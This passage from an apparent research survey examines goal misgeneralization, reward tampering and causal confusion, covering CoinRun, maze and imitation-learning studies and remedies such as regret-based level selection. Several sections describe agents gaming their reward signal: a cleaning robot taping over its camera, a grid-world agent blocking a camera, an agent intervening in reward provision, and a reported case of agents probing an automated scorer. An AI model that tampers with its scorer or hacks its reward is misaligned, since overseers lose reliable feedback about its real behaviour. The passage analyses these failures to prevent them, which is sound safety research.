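Theorem 3 shows why it isn't sufficient. The same model yields a policy for any utility defined on its variables, and in the cleaning example, the best action depends on which column of the table the robot is trying to maximise. A robot that pursues a clean floor vacuums, one that pursues a floor with no dirt in sight uses the rug, and one that pursues the recorded reward tapes over the lens. All three robots can assign the same numbers to every entry in the table. Richens and Everitt present this flexibility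 as a possible explanation of how general competence could emerge from narrow training, but it is a problem for preventing goal misgeneralization because the same model can also serve unintended goals.

The same danger underlies Ngo and colleagues' warning that better outcome predictions can make a planner worse. PlaNet, one of their examples of a planner, simulates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and estimates the total reward. Suppose a cleaning robot built this way has learned to score plans by the recorded reward. At first it wrongly predicts that a picture taped over its lens will fall off 80% of the time, so it estimates a 20% chance of reward from taping and 90% from vacuuming. It vacuums, and the floor is usually clean. Once it learns that the picture stays up 99% of the time, it tapes the picture up instead, and the chance of a clean floor falls from 90%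 to zero.

Inspecting what the robot knows about dirt would not have shown us whether it pursues a clean floor or the recorded reward. Theorem 1 lets us recover every variable that influences the utility. If the utility is a clean floor, these variables include the door and the dirt but not the camera, which has no effect on the floor. If the utility is the recorded reward, they include the camera, the program and everything that influences the floor, because the floor influences the photograph. Assuming that the theorem extends to robots that act, a robot that robustly pursues the recorded reward must model dirt at least as well as one that robustly pursues cleanliness. A detailed model of the camera would be more suspicious, although a robot that pursues cleanliness might also need one if it uses the camera's pictures to find dirt.

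Richens and Everitt do see benefits for safety. Researchers have used causal models to define intent, harm, deception and manipulation, but critics doubt that anyone can obtain the models these definitions require. If capable agents must learn such models, designers could extract and use them. Richens and colleagues similarly suggest that an extracted world model could help people verify that an agent's plans are safe, and that the model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable.

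This could help a system represent what its designers intended. A cleaning robot whose model includes the owner could predict that she would be annoyed to find dirt under the rug. But she might never look there, and her predicted reaction is still a fact about how the world works. Someone has to make the robot act on what she wants, even in cases she would never discover. The extraction procedure has a similar limitation. It infers the agent's knowledge from its choices among the goals it receives, so it works only if the agent pursues those goals, which is uncertain when goals may have misgeneralized.

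### When the scorer is part of the world

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the intended reward, which encourages the task, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. The observed reward comes from a physical process, which usually includes a program, the sensors that supply its input, and often a way for users to correct it. A complete causal model of the environment therefore includes this process.

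By their definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. On a causal graph, the event must lie on a directed path from one of the agent's actions to a reward. For the cleaning robot, one such path runs from taping to the lens, then to the photograph and the reward, without passing through the floor. An instrumental goal can't exist without such a path, but a path doesn't guarantee one, because it also depends on the probabilities.

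Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward program, such as by rewriting it to always return 1, from tampering with its input, as the taped picture does. In their example of input tampering, an agent earns reward for diamonds that appear in a goal area and can add fake diamonds to its own view. It gets the most observed reward by filling its view with fakes and then visiting the goal area.

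*MONA* (2025) describes a similar grid world with a camera. The agent receives an observed reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. The designers' ideal reward is 1 for the first box and −1 for each further one. With two boxes, and ignoring a small penalty per step, an agent that pushes in one box gets an observed reward and an ideal reward of 1. If it first blocks the camera with a box and then pushes both in, its observed reward is 2 and its ideal reward is 0. A planner that maximizes observed reward should choose the second plan if its model of the camera is accurate enough.

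The observed reward in the grid world is wrong by design, so that example is not goal misgeneralization. But the scoring process also causes problems for methods that look for causes when the training reward is nearly or entirely correct. Suppose we train the cleaning robot in two houses, where the camera misses the dirt on 10% of dirty floors in one and 30% in the other. The chance of a reward for a dirty floor then differs between the houses, whereas a photograph with no visible dirt always earns one. Invariant prediction would therefore select the photograph, rather than the state of the floor, as the predictor of reward. With perfect cameras, both relations would be stable, and the method would not favor either.

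Choosing the photograph is correct causal inference, because the photograph directly causes the recorded reward. So if "success" means the recorded reward, the second premise of the argument for causal learning is false, because a system can rely on what causes success and still not follow the intended goal. Varying the houses doesn't solve the problem as long as the training signal comes only from the camera. People would have to inspect some floors themselves and correct the rewards.

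Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a learner can't determine by observation whether its goal is the intended outcome or the reward itself. If we send a large reward to indicate that we like the state of the world, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied us, and "no observation can refute that". Writing for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter illustrate this with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The agent receives the number as its reward through a camera pointed at the box. Past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. A curious agent could place a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward would match the number on the paper, so it would reject the hypothesis that reward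 follows the number on the box.

Interventions are normally the best way to tell a cause from a correlate. Here the experiment works, but it leads the agent away from what we wanted. Cohen and Hutter admit that the argument assumes, among other things, that the agent is rational and advanced, that it considers both hypotheses plausible and that it can run the test without risking much reward. The argument also applies only to agents that maximize expected reward, which trained systems may not do.

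Everitt and colleagues propose several designs that remove the incentive to tamper. One is to have the agent evaluate future situations with its current reward program. A robot considering whether to rewrite the program would judge the resulting room by the old one, which would still detect the dirt. But the old program would also reward the taped picture, so for input tampering they suggest basing the reward on the agent's beliefs instead of its latest observations. A robot that remembers covering the lens should still believe that the floor is dirty, and would earn nothing for the picture. Better causal knowledge would make those beliefs more accurate, but the reward program must also interpret them correctly. Otherwise the agent could earn reward by entering belief states that the program misinterprets.

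An agent could also treat its rewards and corrections as evidence about an intended reward function that it never observes. To do this, the agent needs a rule for how the evidence relates to the intended function. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent can't learn this rule from its data, which include neither the intended function nor the rewards that function would assign, so the designers have to supply the rule.

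One of their proposals avoids this difficulty by having the agent pursue the reward function its users would have given it if it had followed a policy known to be safe. An agent with a good causal model could estimate that function if the users' feedback depends on stable mechanisms that the agent can learn. This is the clearest way better causal understanding could protect an intended goal, but it works only if the designers have already built the agent to pursue that function.

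### What behaviour reveals about a goal

Real systems may not learn to pursue recorded reward, even if doing so would get them more of it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, points out that several rival hypotheses about the motives of AI systems have the same justification. A system might seek reward, follow habits that reward has reinforced, or have some almost arbitrary long-term goal. In each case, it could behave in ways that reinforcement learning selects for. Likewise, a robot that pursues clean floors, one that pursues recorded reward and one with a habit of vacuuming dark specks could all have perfect training records.

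METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that when OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the automated scorer worked, not at stealing answer keys. Agents can therefore investigate the process that scores them, but behaviour alone does not reveal a learned goal, because an agent would have reason to study the scorer whether it pursued a high score for its own sake or needed a passing score for some other purpose.

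Observing an agent in several environments can narrow down which goal it has. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour, and Richens and colleagues cite a result that observers can fully determine this function only if they know the optimal policy in more than one environment. Real agents make mistakes, so observers rarely have an optimal policy to study. Adding environments also helps only if the candidate goals require different actions in some of them, as they would for the cleaning robot in a room with a rug and a camera within reach.

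## Reinforcement learning: when the proxy and the goal fit the training data equally well

In every training level of the coin game, an agent would have earned the same rewards by pursuing the coin as by running to the right-hand end, so the rewards gave no evidence about which goal to learn. In Nastl and Hardt's study, by contrast, causes and correlates carried different information about the target, and using both improved accuracy.

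### The coin, the cheese and the keys

Langosco and colleagues adapted their main experiments from Procgen, a collection of simple video games with randomly generated levels. The coin game is a version of CoinRun, one of these games. The agent's only input is the pixels on the screen. It starts at the left of the level and receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The researchers trained it for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end next to a wall.

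In the test levels, the coin lay in a random accessible place. The number of coins the agent collected is a poor measure of its goal, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often a policy that treated the coin as invisible would miss it. Their agent missed the coin less often, so the coin may have influenced it slightly. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, and their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

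The agent has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates guide the actor's training. On 950 images from the game, the critic gave much higher estimates near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then changed the game so that the agent could pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, but the actor, which had learned to move right, ran through it all 114 times that it got there.

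In a second game, a mouse searches a maze for cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse learned to go to that corner and ignored cheese placed elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues also trained mice with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. Mice trained with larger regions did better, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

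Another version of the maze has no special location. The mouse learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way. This is a failure only if the designers wanted lines. Nothing in the training levels determines whether a red line or a yellow gem should earn a reward, so even a perfect account of what caused reward in those levels would not settle the question. In the coin game, by contrast, the reward program already covers levels with the coin in the middle, so moving the coin would show what earns the reward.

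The proxy in the fourth game, collecting keys, is useful but imperfect. The agent is rewarded for opening chests, and opening a chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

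Shah and colleagues produced a similar failure in Monster Gridworld without changing the game. The agent gets +1 for eating an apple and −1 for colliding with a monster, unless it carries a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. Trained agents often destroy all the monsters after the first 25 steps, which makes shields worthless, so the agent's own success causes the distribution shift. The agent trained on short episodes kept collecting shields, although it had never been rewarded for picking one up, and ate fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200.

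### Five differences from the tabular tasks

| | Tabular tasks | Coin game |
|---|---|---|
| Does the target depend on its causes in the same way in every domain? | Often doubtful | Yes, because the same program pays the same reward for the coin in every level |
| Are the important causes in the data? | Some are missing | Yes, the agent and the coin are on the screen |
| What does relying on causes cost in training? | Usually some accuracy | Nothing |
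| How does the model get its features? | Researchers choose among named columns | The network has to build them from pixels |
| What happens to the proxy? | It mostly keeps some predictive value | Reaching the end earns nothing by itself |

In the coin game, the invariance assumption holds because the reward is a fixed function of the game's state. The coin also fully determines success, so an agent that relied on it would score as well in training as one that ran to the right, and better when the coin moved. The game meets all the conditions of the feature claim, so the tabular results give us no reason to doubt the claim here.

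The method claim is harder to satisfy in the coin game than in the tables because training has to produce a coin detector and connect it to the agent's choices. A wall detector, or a habit of moving right, would earn the same reward.

In the last row, moving the coin breaks the link between the end of the level and the reward, but running right remains a decent strategy because the coin is often on the way. A mouse that goes to the wrong corner of a maze is less likely to find the cheese by accident. CoinRun scores therefore understate how completely an agent has learned the wrong goal.

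### When training error cannot choose

A small calculation shows what happens when two features fit equally well. Let X be a causal feature with mean 0 and variance 1, R a correlate and Y the target. In training, Y = X = R. In the earlier coughing example, noise made one particular mixture of the two features the best predictor. Here, every predictor of the form

aX + (1 − a)R

has zero training error. Suppose that R reverses in a new domain, so that R = −X while Y = X still holds. The prediction becomes (2a − 1)X, and the squared error is

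E[(X − (2a − 1)X)²] = 4(1 − a)².

| a (weight on the cause) | Training error | Error after R reverses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 2.56 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 |

The error can be anything from 0 to 4, and more training data of the same kind would not narrow the range. If R became unrelated noise with variance 1 instead of reversing, the error would be 2(1 − a)², which still depends on a, and the training data do not determine a.

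The learning procedure makes the choice. Suppose we train the predictor w_X·X + w_R·R by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Because X and R are identical in training, every step changes both weights by the same amount. The difference between them never changes, and training stops when they add up to 1. If the weight on X starts out larger than the weight on R by d, the result is

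a = (1 + d)/2.

Equal starting weights give a = 0.5. A random start with d = −0.6 gives a = 0.2, and its error after the reversal is 16 times the error from a start with d = 0.6.

The scale of the inputs also determines which feature the predictor relies on, even though scale is not evidence of causation. If the network receives 3R instead of R and both weights start at zero, the correlate ends up contributing nine times as much to the prediction as the cause does, so a = 0.1 and the error is 3.24. Tripling X instead gives a = 0.9 and an error of 0.04.

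Image-based agents are far more complicated than this, but there is good evidence that random starting points affect their goals. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) simplified the yellow-line maze and trained 100 agents, changing only the random seed that sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference. When the choice was between a green line and a yellow gem, many chose the line and others the gem, and most still navigated well.

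Their explanation is that the agents see an image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. Agents that used the green channel would prefer the green line, and those that used the red channel would prefer the gem. If so, an apparent preference for shape is often an arbitrary choice of channel. The evidence is good but incomplete, since an agent's choice between a red and a green line explained only about 56% of the variation in its choice between a yellow gem and a red line.

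Rare results may be more worrying for anyone who has to approve a trained system. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 512 agents to reach a white line, again changing only the seed. Only one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Testing a few of the others would not have revealed that this could happen.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effect of an agent's earlier learning. They trained 108 agents to reach objects in mazes, some in one stage and others in two stages with different goals, and then had them choose between the objects in 276 pairs. The choices were consistent enough that a single score per object correctly predicted, for about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, which object an agent would choose more often.

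Shape tended to matter more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had found. The two results are compatible because the objects, mazes and networks differed, but they show that "agents prefer colour" is not a general rule. Brown and Young also found that goals from the first stage persisted after the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned to value the new feature much less than they otherwise would have.

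The two-weight predictor shows one way this could happen. Suppose that a first stage trains it to rely entirely on R. When X and R agree in the second stage, its error is already zero, so training does not shift any weight to X. Brown and Young use a related but richer model, which simulates how a few hidden variables change during training, and it predicted the agents' choices well. So far such predictions work in small mazes with coloured shapes. If they also worked for larger systems, designers could learn in advance which proxy a training plan favours.

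### Varied levels and levels chosen for regret

The simplest way to distinguish the goal from the proxy is to include training levels in which the proxy fails. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably, and more randomization helped further. Shah and colleagues placed the coin randomly within the last 20% of the level during training, and their agent could handle coins anywhere in the level.

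Small shares aren't always enough. If R reverses in a share p of the training data in the two-feature example, a predictor that follows only R has a training error of 4p, or 0.08 when p is 2%. The cause fits the data better, but only slightly, so training that stops a little short of a perfect fit could still produce a predictor that follows the proxy.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, proves a similar result for reinforcement learning. A level is "distinguishing" if a policy that is optimal for the proxy can do badly on the true goal there. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, a policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses at most α in average true reward. When α ≤ ε, training that only finds a policy within ε of the best average can therefore produce one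 that follows the proxy.

They tested this in three small grid worlds based on the games of Langosco and colleagues. In two of the games, agents trained in the ordinary way on randomly drawn levels misgeneralized until levels that distinguish the proxy from the goal made up about 10% of training. In the third, where the mouse has to tell cheese from a dish, 1% was enough.

As a remedy, they propose choosing levels by regret, the shortfall in total reward (the return) compared with the best policy, measured here on each level separately. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there. When the cheese is elsewhere, its regret is close to the full value of the cheese. An adversary, a program that searches for levels with high regret, will therefore tend to select levels where the proxy fails, even if nobody has specified the proxy. The agent trains on those levels,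 and the adversary searches again.

The paper proves that the ideal version of this method, which minimizes the largest regret on any level, rules out goal misgeneralization within the space of levels. A policy that can observe which level it is in could in principle be optimal in all of them, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε on every level, and on any mixture of levels it encounters after training.

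In practice, an adversary has to estimate regret and search for levels where it is high. The simpler adversary in these experiments stores high-regret levels and trains the agent on them repeatedly. A more advanced one, called ACCEL, also makes small edits to stored levels. In the corner game, every version of the method produced agents that generalized correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed about 10%. When ACCEL was given the exact best return for each level, it was robust in all three games at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

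Exact returns are rarely available, so in practice the adversary estimates regret from the highest return the agent has ever achieved on a level. In the keys-and-chests game, the agent seldom gets a high return by luck on levels with few chests, so the adversary underestimates regret on the very levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse in that game than ordinary training. If no training level distinguishes the two, the adversary can't find one unless its edits can create it.

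Both approaches rely on the reward function being correct in unusual levels. Designers who vary the levels also have to guess which feature to vary. Shah and colleagues call this the core difficulty, because a training set has countless features that never change, such as the absence of a pandemic. Training on high-regret levels replaces the guess with a search through the levels a generator or simulator can produce.

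Neither approach needs a causal training method. Moving the coin while leaving the wall in place tests which one causes the reward, and an agent can learn from the result through ordinary training. Methods such as invariant risk minimization also can't distinguish the proxy from the goal when both fit the training data equally well. They could still be useful where the proxy's relation to the reward varies, but too little for ordinary training to stop the agent from relying on the proxy.

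### Several hypotheses and an outside judge

The reward function may not be available in new levels, for example if it depended on human judgements that are no longer being made. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) let an agent explore 50 *CoinRun* levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward. A program called ACE compared the images from these levels with the training data and constructed two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

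A person can then look at two images, one that scores highly under each function, and choose the right function, which takes a single bit of information. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels with the chosen function as its reward. A "prudent" version received no human answer and maximized the average of the two functions. Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 levels.

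| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random mixture of moving and jumping right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, with one human choice | 71.70% |

The human choice raised the agent's lead over the simple right-moving policy from 3.6 to 16.2 points. In at least one level, the ACE agent jumped past the coin and turned back for it, while the standard agent stayed at the wall. This is good evidence that the ACE agent pursued the coin. It still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and Armstrong and colleagues don't compare it with an agent trained on randomly placed coins, so we can't tell how much of the gap it closed. ACE is also proprietary, and it was tested in one game by a team that included people from the company behind it. The team's claim that ACE could scale to a full solution goes far beyond this evidence.

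Averaging the hypotheses works fairly well in CoinRun because an agent can fetch the coin and then go to the end. It would work less well where the two goals require opposite actions. In the two-feature example, the hypotheses "follow X" and "follow R" correspond to a = 1 and a = 0, and their average has an error of 1 after R reverses. One correct answer about a case where they disagree shows which hypothesis is right and reduces the error to zero.

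Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, replaced the human judge with the language model GPT-4. They trained a mouse for two-thirds of its planned 75 million steps with the cheese in or near the upper right corner, then gave GPT-4 examples of the mouse's behaviour. In 80% of their queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart. It suggested varying the location.

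They then ran the mouse in mazes with the cheese in random places and collected GPT-4's preferences on about 1,800 pairs of attempts. They trained a reward model on these preferences and used it in place of the original reward for the rest of the mouse's training. The mouse itself never trained on the new mazes.

This improved generalization for 7 of 10 sizes of the region where the cheese could appear and made no difference for the other three. One of those three was size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner. It probably made no difference there because the reward model penalizes going to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere, and the cheese was never elsewhere in the mazes where training resumed. So a better reward model is not enough if the agent never encounters situations where it would change the reward.

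The prompt told GPT-4 that the mouse should get to the cheese and that this behaviour should generalize, so GPT-4 only had to apply the intended goal to new cases, not discover it. It correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese in 77% of 100 examples. Half of the paths did, so guessing would have scored 50%. GPT-4 could solve only 10% of the mazes itself. Nait El Barj and Sautory see this as promising for supervising agents on tasks that the supervisor can't do. The result supports that only modestly, because checking a path through a small maze is much easier than judging most real work.

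| Remedy | What supplies the missing information | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More varied levels | Designers choose what to vary, and the reward function scores the new levels | Random coins in 2% of levels greatly helped in CoinRun; other games needed about 1% or 10% |
| Levels chosen for high regret | A search finds the rare levels, and the reward function scores them | 1% was enough in the corner game; worse than ordinary training in keys and chests with ACCEL and estimated regret |
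| Several reward hypotheses | New levels without rewards, plus one human choice | Coin reached in 71.7% of levels, up from 59.1% |
| Feedback from a language model | A description of the goal, which the model applies to new cases | Better for 7 of 10 region sizes; no gain with the cheese always in the corner |

The scores come from different games and measures, so they can't be used to rank the remedies. Which remedy to choose depends mostly on the designer's resources. A designer with a simulator and a trustworthy reward function has good reason to try high-regret training, if the regret estimates are reliable. But a designer who can only collect unlabelled examples from the new setting needs a method that generates hypotheses and a person who can judge between them.

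Designers can also look for a proxy in the trained policy itself. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) does this in a small grid world where the goal is always in the top right corner. Its policies are decision trees, which people can read, and the tree showed that the agent had learned to solve that layout without learning the general goal. Inspecting the policy can reveal the problem before deployment, but someone still has to change the training to fix it. A policy that works from pixels would also be much harder to read.

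### Would a capable agent notice the ambiguity?

Perhaps only weak agents fail in this way. An agent that could do science would notice that its past rewards fit both "get the coin" and "reach the end". When it met a coin in the middle of a level, it could try both or ask someone. On this argument, an agent that can't do this is not capable enough to be very dangerous.

The agents in the coin game do not refute this argument, because they had no way to notice their mistake. They had no memory, saw only the current screen, and had stopped learning before the test. Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent is a better test, because it received its past reward as an observation. It could in principle have worked out that its new partner was leading it to the wrong spheres, but it kept following and collecting penalties. But it was a small agent whose training partners had always known the right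 order, so it may never have learned what repeated penalties meant.

The objection's main weakness is that it assumes the agent is trying to find out what its rewards were for. An agent that has learned to pursue the right-hand end has no reason to find this out. It may understand that the designers wanted the coin, but that doesn't make getting the coin a better way to reach the end. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary scheduling assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurant tables for a user called Alice. When she asks for a video call during the pandemic, the assistant knows she prefers one but still tries to talk her out of it.

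*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a formal version of this reply. Let U be the training objective, and let Ũ be another objective that has exactly the same optimal policies in every training situation. Suppose that in some new situation, every policy that is optimal for Ũ scores very badly on U. Consider an agent that pursues Ũ capably everywhere and has a correct model of everything except the utility. It behaves optimally for U in training, so training can't distinguish it from an agent that pursues U. If training can produce every capable agent that is optimal in training, it can produce this one, which will misgeneralize in the new situation.

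The proof does not show that the failure is likely, because it assumes that training can produce any such agent, without accounting for the learner's biases. If those biases strongly favoured the intended goal, the bad agent would be rare. The experiments with mazes and coins suggest that the biases often don't favour that goal, at least in small networks trained from scratch.

An agent could behave as the objection describes if its designers built it to be uncertain about its goal. It would keep several candidate goals that fit its training and ask a person when those goals favor different actions. If 20 features had all agreed in training and exactly one of them was the right guide, five well-chosen yes-or-no questions could identify it. This works only if the right feature is on the list and the agent can find situations that split the candidates roughly in half. Shah and colleagues also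 warn that an agent that acts only when all its candidates agree may be too cautious to be useful, and that the behavior of one that averages over them depends heavily on how plausible it considered each at the start.

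## Imitation learning: when extra information makes the learner worse

Imitation learning trains a system on recordings of an expert doing the task instead of on a reward. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, is ordinary prediction. The inputs describe the situation at each moment, the target is the expert's next action, and training minimizes the average error. Among methods for training systems that act, this is the most similar to Nastl and Hardt's tabular tasks. Extra inputs helped in those tasks, but in imitation learning an extra input can make a working system useless.

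### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine) illustrates this with two neural networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees only the road. Both networks predict the recorded actions well, but only the one without the dashboard drives well, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on.

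The light shows whether the driver was already braking. A driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking, so the light predicts the next action without causing it.

A made-up example illustrates how strong the incentive to rely on the brake light can be. Suppose the expert brakes exactly when a pedestrian is in front of the car. If the road is clear, there is a 2% chance that a pedestrian steps out before the next frame. If a pedestrian is there, there is a 10% chance that they leave, so on average one frame in six contains a pedestrian. In 95% of frames, the learner's camera correctly reports whether anyone is there. The brake light shows whether the car was braking in the previous frame.

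| Rule | Agreement with the expert in the recordings | Agreement on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Brake when the camera reports a pedestrian | 95% | 95% |
| Brake when the light is on | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| Brake when both conditions hold | 97.5% | 83.3% |

The last rule is the most accurate one possible for a learner with these inputs, but on the road it never brakes. The car sets off with the light off. When a pedestrian steps out, the camera reports it. But in the recordings, the light was off when the expert had seen a clear road a moment earlier, so even with the camera's report the chance of a pedestrian is only 28%, and the learner drives on. Because it didn't brake, the light is still off in the next frame, which again counts as evidence of a clear road. The learner therefore keeps driving no matter how many times in a row the camera reports a pedestrian.

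The pedestrians behave as they did in the recordings, but the learner now controls the light, so the light no longer reflects the expert's knowledge of the road.

### Five environments with one input too many

De Haan and colleagues tested this in MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock its way up a hill, in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and in the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained experts by reinforcement learning, recorded them, and cloned each one twice using the same network design and recordings. The "confounded" clone also received the previous action, as an extra number or as a small symbol on the game screen. The "original" clone received random noise instead of the number, or the game screen without the symbol.

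Both the original and the confounded clones had almost no error on recordings held back from training. When they acted, the confounded clones either needed many more demonstrations to match the original ones or failed completely. In Pong, the confounded clone played worse than the original even though it predicted the expert's actions better.

De Haan and colleagues also cite driving tests by other researchers in a realistic video game. Networks given the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than networks without it, but they drove about half as far, needed more interventions (2.9 versus 1.3) and had more collisions (6.5 versus 3.4). The collision counts varied so much between runs that this difference alone would prove little.

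### Choosing among many causal graphs

The remedy in the paper starts from n separate features, some unknown subset of which causes the expert's actions. There are 2ⁿ possible subsets, each corresponding to a causal graph. One network f learns to act on all of them. It receives a mask G, which is a list of n ones and zeros, along with the features X that the mask lets through:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G).

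Every training example comes with a random mask. After training, the learner has a policy for each subset and has to choose one, which it can do in two ways.

- **Trial in the environment.** The learner plays an episode with one mask and records the total score. A linear regression over the episodes so far gives each feature a weight w, which estimates how much the feature helps. The learner draws its next mask with probability proportional to exp(w·G), so it increasingly favours features that have helped, and at the end it keeps the most probable mask.
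- **Expert queries.** The learner collects situations where the masks disagree most, asks the expert what to do there, and fits the weights to how well each mask predicts the answers.

The regression keeps the number of trials small because the learner estimates one weight per feature instead of testing every mask. Hopper's 14 features allow 16,384 masks, and the 30 features that a separate network extracted from Pong's images allow about a billion. The regression assumes that each feature helps or hurts roughly independently of the others.

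| Environment | Trial in the environment | Expert queries | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | Close to the original clone after tens of episodes | Closed part of the gap | DAgger needed hundreds of queries |
| Hopper | Close to the original clone after tens of episodes | Closed part of the gap | DAgger needed tens of thousands of queries; GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes |
| Pong and UpNDown | Matched an original clone that used the same extracted features | Ineffective | GAIL did no better than chance |
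| Enduro | Improved on the confounded clone | Ineffective | GAIL did no better than chance |

DAgger repeatedly collects the expert's choice of action in situations the learner's own actions have led to. GAIL trains a learner in the environment until a second network can't distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's.

In MountainCar and Hopper, the method selected exactly the true causes. In Pong, it kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the symbol. It works less well when no single input corresponds to a cause. In MountainCar, where the agent loses a point at each time step, the method scored −137 after 30 episodes and −140 after 20 queries. When de Haan and colleagues rotated the three inputs so that each mixed causes with the previous action, the scores fell to −145 and −165.

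A standard statistical test on the recordings could not have replaced the trials. In such a test, a feature counts as a cause if it still carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known. In MountainCar, the previous state and action completely determine the car's current state, so its features carry hardly any further information. The two true causes retained 0.013 and 0.019 bits and the nuisance feature 0.027, so the test would have found no causes.

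### Feedback makes the difference

A driving policy's actions partly determine its next input, whereas an income predictor's mistakes don't change anyone's occupation or marital status. This difference explains why extra inputs helped on the tabular data and hurt here, and whether the inputs are causes has little to do with it.

The brake lights of cars in the next lane also predict the expert's braking, because their drivers react to the same pedestrians. Like the dashboard light, they don't cause the expert's braking if the expert never looks at those cars. But a learner that used them would stop for pedestrians its camera had missed, and unlike the dashboard light, they would still come on if the learner failed to brake.

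A learner that relies only on true causes can still fail through feedback. For example, a car's position in its lane causes the expert's steering, and the steering then changes the car's position. A clone that steers slightly wrong will drift into positions that the expert never occupied, which the recordings don't cover.

### Copying the last action

A network can also infer the nuisance feature from its other inputs. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) study cloned policies that see the last two observations, from which a network can often work out the previous action. They call the resulting tendency to repeat that action the copycat problem. When a driver waits at a red light and then sets off, a policy that always repeats the last action is wrong only once in the long recorded sequence, but it would never set off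 when driving on its own.

To measure copying, they trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. For all six simulated robots, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. The network's squared error on the clone's actions was about a third of its error on the expert's for HalfCheetah, and about a fortieth for Humanoid. Clones whose actions were more predictable also tended to earn less reward. One walking robot fell because its right knee stayed extended, and some HalfCheetah clones never started to move.

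Their remedy uses only the recordings. A second network learns to predict the previous action from the current action and the clone's internal representation, while the clone learns to prevent this. The clone can keep information that the two actions share and loses only the remaining information about the previous action. Wen and colleagues report significantly better performance across their tasks, but they had to specify which nuisance variable to remove.

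### Too little data, or something only the expert knew

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, reject the causal diagnosis. The previous state and action, which de Haan and colleagues called a confounder, are both in the data, so a learner can take them into account. Plain cloning recovers the expert's policy if the network can represent it and has unlimited data covering every situation. On this view, the clones failed because of limited data or unsuitable networks, and they made their few errors in places where feedback would amplify them.

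If a clone errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert encounters, the worst-case number of errors over T steps grows as T²ε, because one error can spoil all the later steps. Asking the expert what to do in the situations the learner itself reaches can reduce this to Tε. With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, this would reduce the number of errors from 100 to 0.1.

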